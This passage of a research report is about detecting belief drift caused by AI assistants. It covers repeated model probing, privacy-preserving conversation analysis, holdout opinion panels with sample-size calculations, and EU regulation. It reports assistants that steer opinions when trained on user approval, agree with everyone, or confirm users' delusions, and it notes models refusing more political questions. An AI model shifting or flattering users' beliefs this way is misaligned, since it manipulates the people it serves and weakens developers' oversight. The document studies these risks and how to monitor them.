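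Participants rated the six models quite differently, finding DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable but giving GPT-5 lower marks on most of these qualities. Yet the models' effects on opinions did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so choosing the best-liked model would probably not have changed average opinions much. This is mildly reassuring about selection between existing products, but the study didn't test what happens when a developer repeatedly trains one model on approval.

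Deliberative polls can also be a poor guide. Experts have to choose the briefing materials, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant might also know something important that the participants did not, and be right to move people in the opposite direction from the poll.

Hewitt and colleagues do not recommend the benchmark as a training target. An assistant rewarded for matching the polls might learn to steer people towards the known results, since quite different means can produce the same average opinions. The benchmark is more useful for checking a finished model. It measures the change in opinion directly, so it could reveal incidental as well as incentivized shifts, but it requires people to take part in both a poll and an experiment.

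### Combining the standards

A developer could allow only influence that is acceptable by every standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes a strict version of this rule, in which the user must rate the system at least as highly as having no system, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone meets this condition. *Constructive Alignment* objects that under such a rule the system should often do nothing. It instead proposes that the system try to improve the user's well-being within limits on several kinds of harm. It does not say how strict the limits should be, and nobody has trained an assistant this way.

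A more practical combination would use different standards for different kinds of questions. A developer could judge factual claims by their accuracy, and advice with visible results in hindsight. On contested policies, the developer could give approval little weight and, where a recent deliberative poll exists, compare the model's effect on opinions with the effect of deliberation. The developer could then limit the model's behavior according to how people want an assistant to influence them, for instance by stopping it from volunteering opinions.

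Whatever the training objective, the developer must also apply it when choosing between versions. During training, a path-specific reward removes the incentive to change users, but an A/B test on return visits can restore it by favouring whichever version has changed users in ways that make them return more often. The same test could lead the developer to discard a model trained on hindsight feedback because its users came back slightly less often, even if they had made better decisions.

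## Measuring belief drift across a user population

A developer has to find out whether its users' opinions are shifting, whatever objective it trains on. Repeating the same measurement across many users and successive versions of an assistant can reveal a shift too small to notice in any one conversation. Some of the methods needed are already in use. Researchers ask commercial models the same questions every week, Anthropic analyses large samples of conversations without staff reading them, and online platforms withhold new features from some users for years. No company has reported combining these methods with regular surveys of what its users believe.

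### Asking every version the same questions

The simplest design is to ask each version of a model the same opinion questions and record how the answers change, without involving users. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose doing this daily or weekly for many models, on a wide range of topics.

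They want the record to start now because nobody can reconstruct it later. A researcher who wonders in 2028 whether a chatbot affected an election can't put new questions to the chatbot as it was during the election. Companies also change a model's default instructions, and perhaps the model itself, without always saying so.

Metaxa and Engler already run a system called AI Watchman, which prompts language models on hundreds of topics each week. In August 2025, its results suggested that GPT-4.1 had begun refusing more requests about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler say that such changes may reflect a company's internal decisions, but that their data can't prove it.

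Models answer the same prompt differently each time, so one recommendation is to ask each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 300 topics, 20 repeats and ten models, a weekly run produces 60,000 answers, or 3.1 million a year, in a single language. Twenty repeats can reveal a jump in refusals but not a slight lean. If an assistant mentions a policy's benefits first in half of its answers, the share in a sample of 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 400 answers from each version, so a monitor would have to pool about 20 topics and look for a habit common to all of them.

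This design protects users' privacy, but it measures only what models write. It can also miss an assistant that agrees with everyone, because the assistant would seem neutral when tested from an account that has no saved memories and expresses no opinion. A monitor could ask each question as a supporter, as an opponent and without taking a side, but this would triple the number of queries.

Researchers could compare the dates of sudden changes in the record with public opinion polls. But as the abortion example shows, this could easily mislead them, because a heated debate in a state legislature may change both a company's policy and the public's views in the same week.

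### Analysing conversations without reading them

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
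3. Another model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. A further model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see only summaries and counts. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. It led Anthropic to a network of accounts that were generating keywords to manipulate search engines, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. A slight slant across many answers is similar, in that it may not be noticeable in any one of them. In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse, such as people producing campaign material, but not for changes in voters' opinions.

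An operator could adapt the method by having a model record, for every conversation about immigration, whether the user favours more or less of it. The operator could then compare the shares under two versions of the assistant. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points from 50% takes about 10,000 relevant conversations per version. If one conversation in 200 is about immigration, the operator would have to search 2 million per version. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so the search would cost about $1,000 per version.

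Conversations are poor evidence of opinions. Someone who asks for the case against immigration may be writing a school essay. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to make a judgement will make one even without evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running because they prefer to sit still. Anthropic measured how accurately the system identified conversation topics, but did not validate its judgements of users' emotions or of the model's behaviour.

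Changes in who uses the assistant can look like changes of opinion. Randomly assigning users to versions of the assistant would control for this, but a new version might still change which subjects people raise or how freely they express their views.

Clio also cannot follow individual users over time. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts in their study of distorted beliefs, and Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study. Clio could show that users in October expressed different opinions from users in March, but not that any user had changed their mind.

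Outsiders have had some access since 2026 to the tool, which Anthropic had by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose to study how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers. Because nobody could read the conversations behind a category, errors caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

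The privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can leak sensitive details. They tested a local copy of the system with synthetic medical conversations.

### Opinion panels and holdout groups

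An operator would have to ask users what they believe. It could keep a randomly chosen group on an older version of the assistant, survey both groups before and after the update, and compare how their answers changed. News and elections would reach both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance would suggest that the assistant caused it, provided that similar people in each group answered.

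Holdout groups are already common. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep holdout groups to measure the combined effect of many product changes over a long period. Researchers used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of advertising.

Surveys that could track belief drift exist in a limited form. Anthropic interviews Claude users for research, and under its privacy notice it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude and compare several interviews with the same person to see how their views change. But without a randomly assigned comparison group, interviews can't separate Claude's influence from other influences on a person's views. Hewitt and colleagues used such a group and suggest using DeliberationBench for monitoring, but each new version of a model would need a new experiment.

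The size of a panel depends on the shift it has to detect. If d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the earlier sample-size formula becomes 16/d² people per group. A survey taken beforehand reduces this, because it accounts for much of the variation between people. If answers to the two surveys have a correlation of r, each group needs about

n = 16(1 − r²) / d².

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier survey (r = 0.8) |
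|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,100 | 400 |
| 0.034 | 13,800 | 5,000 |
| 0.017 | 55,400 | 19,900 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 57,600 |

Eight weeks of hidden argument about a universal basic income produced a difference of 0.034. The experiment's standard error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, so it was more precise than the last column assumes. This is why the similar experiment on agreement proposed earlier would need only about 2,800 people per group.

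Many people ignore surveys. If one in twenty users completed both, a study would have to invite 1.15 million users in each group to detect a difference of 0.01. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so OpenAI could do this with less than 0.3% of them. An outside team that paid each respondent $10 would spend over a million dollars, and it still couldn't control which version of ChatGPT each person received. Outsiders can build their own chat platform, as one team did for the basic income experiment, but only the operator can readily run the largest tests on its own product.

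The required sample size rises further if most users never discuss the subject. If a tenth of users discuss it and their opinions move by 0.034, the average for all users moves by 0.0034, which takes nearly 1.4 million people per group to detect with one survey. Comparing only those who discussed the subject would be biased if one version brought it up more often. The operator could instead select people who had discussed it before the experiment began, but using their conversation history to decide whom to survey is more intrusive.

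Keeping the same holdout group for a long time makes gradual drift much easier to detect. Suppose twelve monthly updates each move opinion by 0.01 in the same direction, and the effects add up. Testing each update separately would take 160,000 people per group, but after a year the gap is 0.12, and 1,100 per group would be enough to detect it. A company that compares each version only with its predecessor, as OpenAI appears to have done before it withdrew its GPT-4o update, loses this advantage.

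People in a long holdout must use a year-old assistant that knows less and makes more mistakes. Some will leave, and those who stay may no longer resemble the other group. The comparison also combines the effects of everything that changed during the year, including improvements in the assistant's factual knowledge. To isolate the effect of user approval, the operator would need two versions that differ only in whether training used that approval.

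A panel can be less intrusive than Clio in one respect, because the analysis needs only each person's answers and group, not transcripts. But the company would be collecting political opinions, which people may not want it to have. It could protect users by having software on their devices randomly reverse a quarter of yes-or-no answers before sending them. No single answer would be reliable evidence of what someone thinks. The reversals would halve the measured difference between the groups, so the survey would need about four times as many people.

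### Returning both groups to the same version

Google faced a similar measurement problem with advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general (ad blindness). An ordinary A/B test can't answer this, because a group that clicks less may have learned to ignore ads or may just be seeing worse ones. Seasonal changes and other system updates also alter the direct effect of the ads, often by more than the learned effect, and they found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

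They solved this by giving both groups the same ads again at the end of the experiment, usually after about three months. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

This method gives no results until the experiment is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a comparison they could make while the experiment was running. Each day they gave the new version to a fresh random sample of users who normally had the old one, and compared them with people who had been using the new version all along. Both groups saw the same system that day, but only the long-term users had had time to learn from it.

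*Focus on the Long-Term*, a Google research paper, found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked changed their willingness to click. Their willingness moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A short test might have favoured more ads, because the loss from ad blindness takes time to appear.

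Opinions may also take time to settle. In the experiment on social media and mental health, the one-sided assistant's effect faded by about half in a month. If opinions approach a new level at the same rate, a week-long A/B test would measure about 15% of the eventual shift and a three-month test about 88%.

An assistant's operator could copy the Google design by giving two groups different versions for three months and then moving everyone to the same one. Ratings and return visits require this last step because they depend on the answers people are currently getting. Once everyone has the same version, any remaining difference in ratings or visits between the groups must be left over from the earlier period. An opinion survey doesn't strictly require the last step, since people can answer it without the assistant present.

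This could test the strong conclusion, that a change in belief itself raises the score. If that conclusion is right, people who had used the more agreeable version should now hold firmer opinions and return more often. But they might return out of habit, so the operator would need to know whether other versions that built the same habit without changing opinions also made people return more often.

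Notes saved to memory under one version would affect the next version's answers, so the operator would have to switch memory off for both groups. People who liked a warmer version might resent losing it and give its replacement low ratings. The operator would also have to act quickly, because if half of a 0.034 shift disappeared within a month, a single survey would need 55,400 people per group to detect the rest, instead of 13,800. Comparing ratings and visits needs no more personal data than an ordinary A/B test, but adding a survey raises the same privacy problem as any other panel.

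### Influence that spreads to the holdout group

Holdout groups, like the experiments on social media feeds, can miss effects that spread between groups. Users may repeat an assistant's claims to friends in the holdout group or publish articles the assistant helped write. If an opinion spread until both groups held it equally, the experiment would show no difference between them, even though the whole population had changed. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own work, since assigning users at random couldn't show how advertisers and publishers would react.

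Assigning whole towns to a version would capture more of this influence, but people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each extra respondent there adds less information. If m people respond in each town, and the opinions of two people from the same town have a correlation of ρ, the required number of people rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 1,000 respondents per town and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting a difference of 0.034 with one survey would take about 152,000 people per group, spread over 152 towns. Surveying more people in each town would barely reduce the number of towns needed.

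Regular polls of the general public include every indirect effect, but they have no comparison group. They could show that people in a country had become more hostile to rent control without showing that an assistant contributed to the change.

### Harm to a small minority

An operator who measures only the average belief would need an enormous survey to detect a serious change in a few people. Suppose a new version raises the share of users with a particular delusion from 0.10% to 0.15%, and each additional person's belief moves by 50 points on a 100-point scale. The average moves by 0.025 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 22 points, as belief changes did in the PUPPET study, the operator would need about 12 million people per group to detect this shift.

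Counting the people who hold the delusion would require surveying only about 80,000 people per group. But some people answer surveys carelessly or as a joke. If an extra 1% of each group claimed to hold the belief for those reasons, the number needed would rise to about 710,000.

Conversation analysis suits this problem better because the transcript shows when an assistant has confirmed a user's delusion. If a new version raised the rate of severe reality distortion potential from the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found to 0.1%, an operator could detect the increase with about 240,000 conversations from each version, or somewhat more if some conversations came from the same user. False alarms would not matter much if the classifier made them equally often for both versions.

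Standard Clio reports are less suitable for finding the people an assistant has harmed most, because they omit small groups to protect privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops that protection and lets a few authorized staff trace results to individual accounts, so finding these people involves the greatest loss of privacy.

### What the law can require

A company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that its product is changing people's politics. Metaxa and Engler cite a review that found proposals, but no enacted state laws, on election misinformation from chatbots in the United States. They want legal protection for outside researchers because some social media companies have taken legal action against people who studied them.

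Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems with either this objective or this effect, so a company can break the law without wanting to distort anyone's decisions. But the word "purposefully" makes it doubtful whether the ban covers a habit that nobody chose, such as putting a policy's benefits before its drawbacks. Changed opinions alone are also not enough to trigger the ban, because it requires distorted behaviour, and a slight harm to each of many people may not count as significant.

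The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the prohibited practices also started, and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

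Anyone can now report a suspected violation to the AI Office, as Gao Ya explained in the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August 2026. That works for harms people notice, but people who don't notice their opinions drifting have no reason to complain. The office's separate whistleblower channel may be more useful, since employees can see the results of A/B tests.

Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a way to do so. Metaxa and Engler point out that the code requires developers to address harmful manipulation, which could include manipulation of a model's political answers. The code covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, so it comes closer to the problem than Article 5. However, it describes the distortion as "strategic", which fits a propaganda campaign better than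 a by-product of training on user approval.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is a better match for unintended drift because it requires the largest services to assess risks that arise from how they work, including effects on public debate and elections, whether or not anyone intended them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in this group as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

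OpenAI must now assess and reduce these risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users but accounts for only part of ChatGPT's use. A long conversation about immigration that never triggers a web search might not be covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to settle many such questions through its supervision over the coming months.

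Researchers also can't get survey answers from a company that has never asked its users about their opinions. But the company does know which version each user received in its A/B tests, and researchers could request that information for volunteers who agreed to release it. They could then survey the volunteers and use the company's random assignment to compare opinions between versions. With an earlier survey to compare against, about 10,000 volunteers split between two versions would be enough to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and the company would never see their answers. Whether the Digital Services Act entitles researchers to make such a request is untested.
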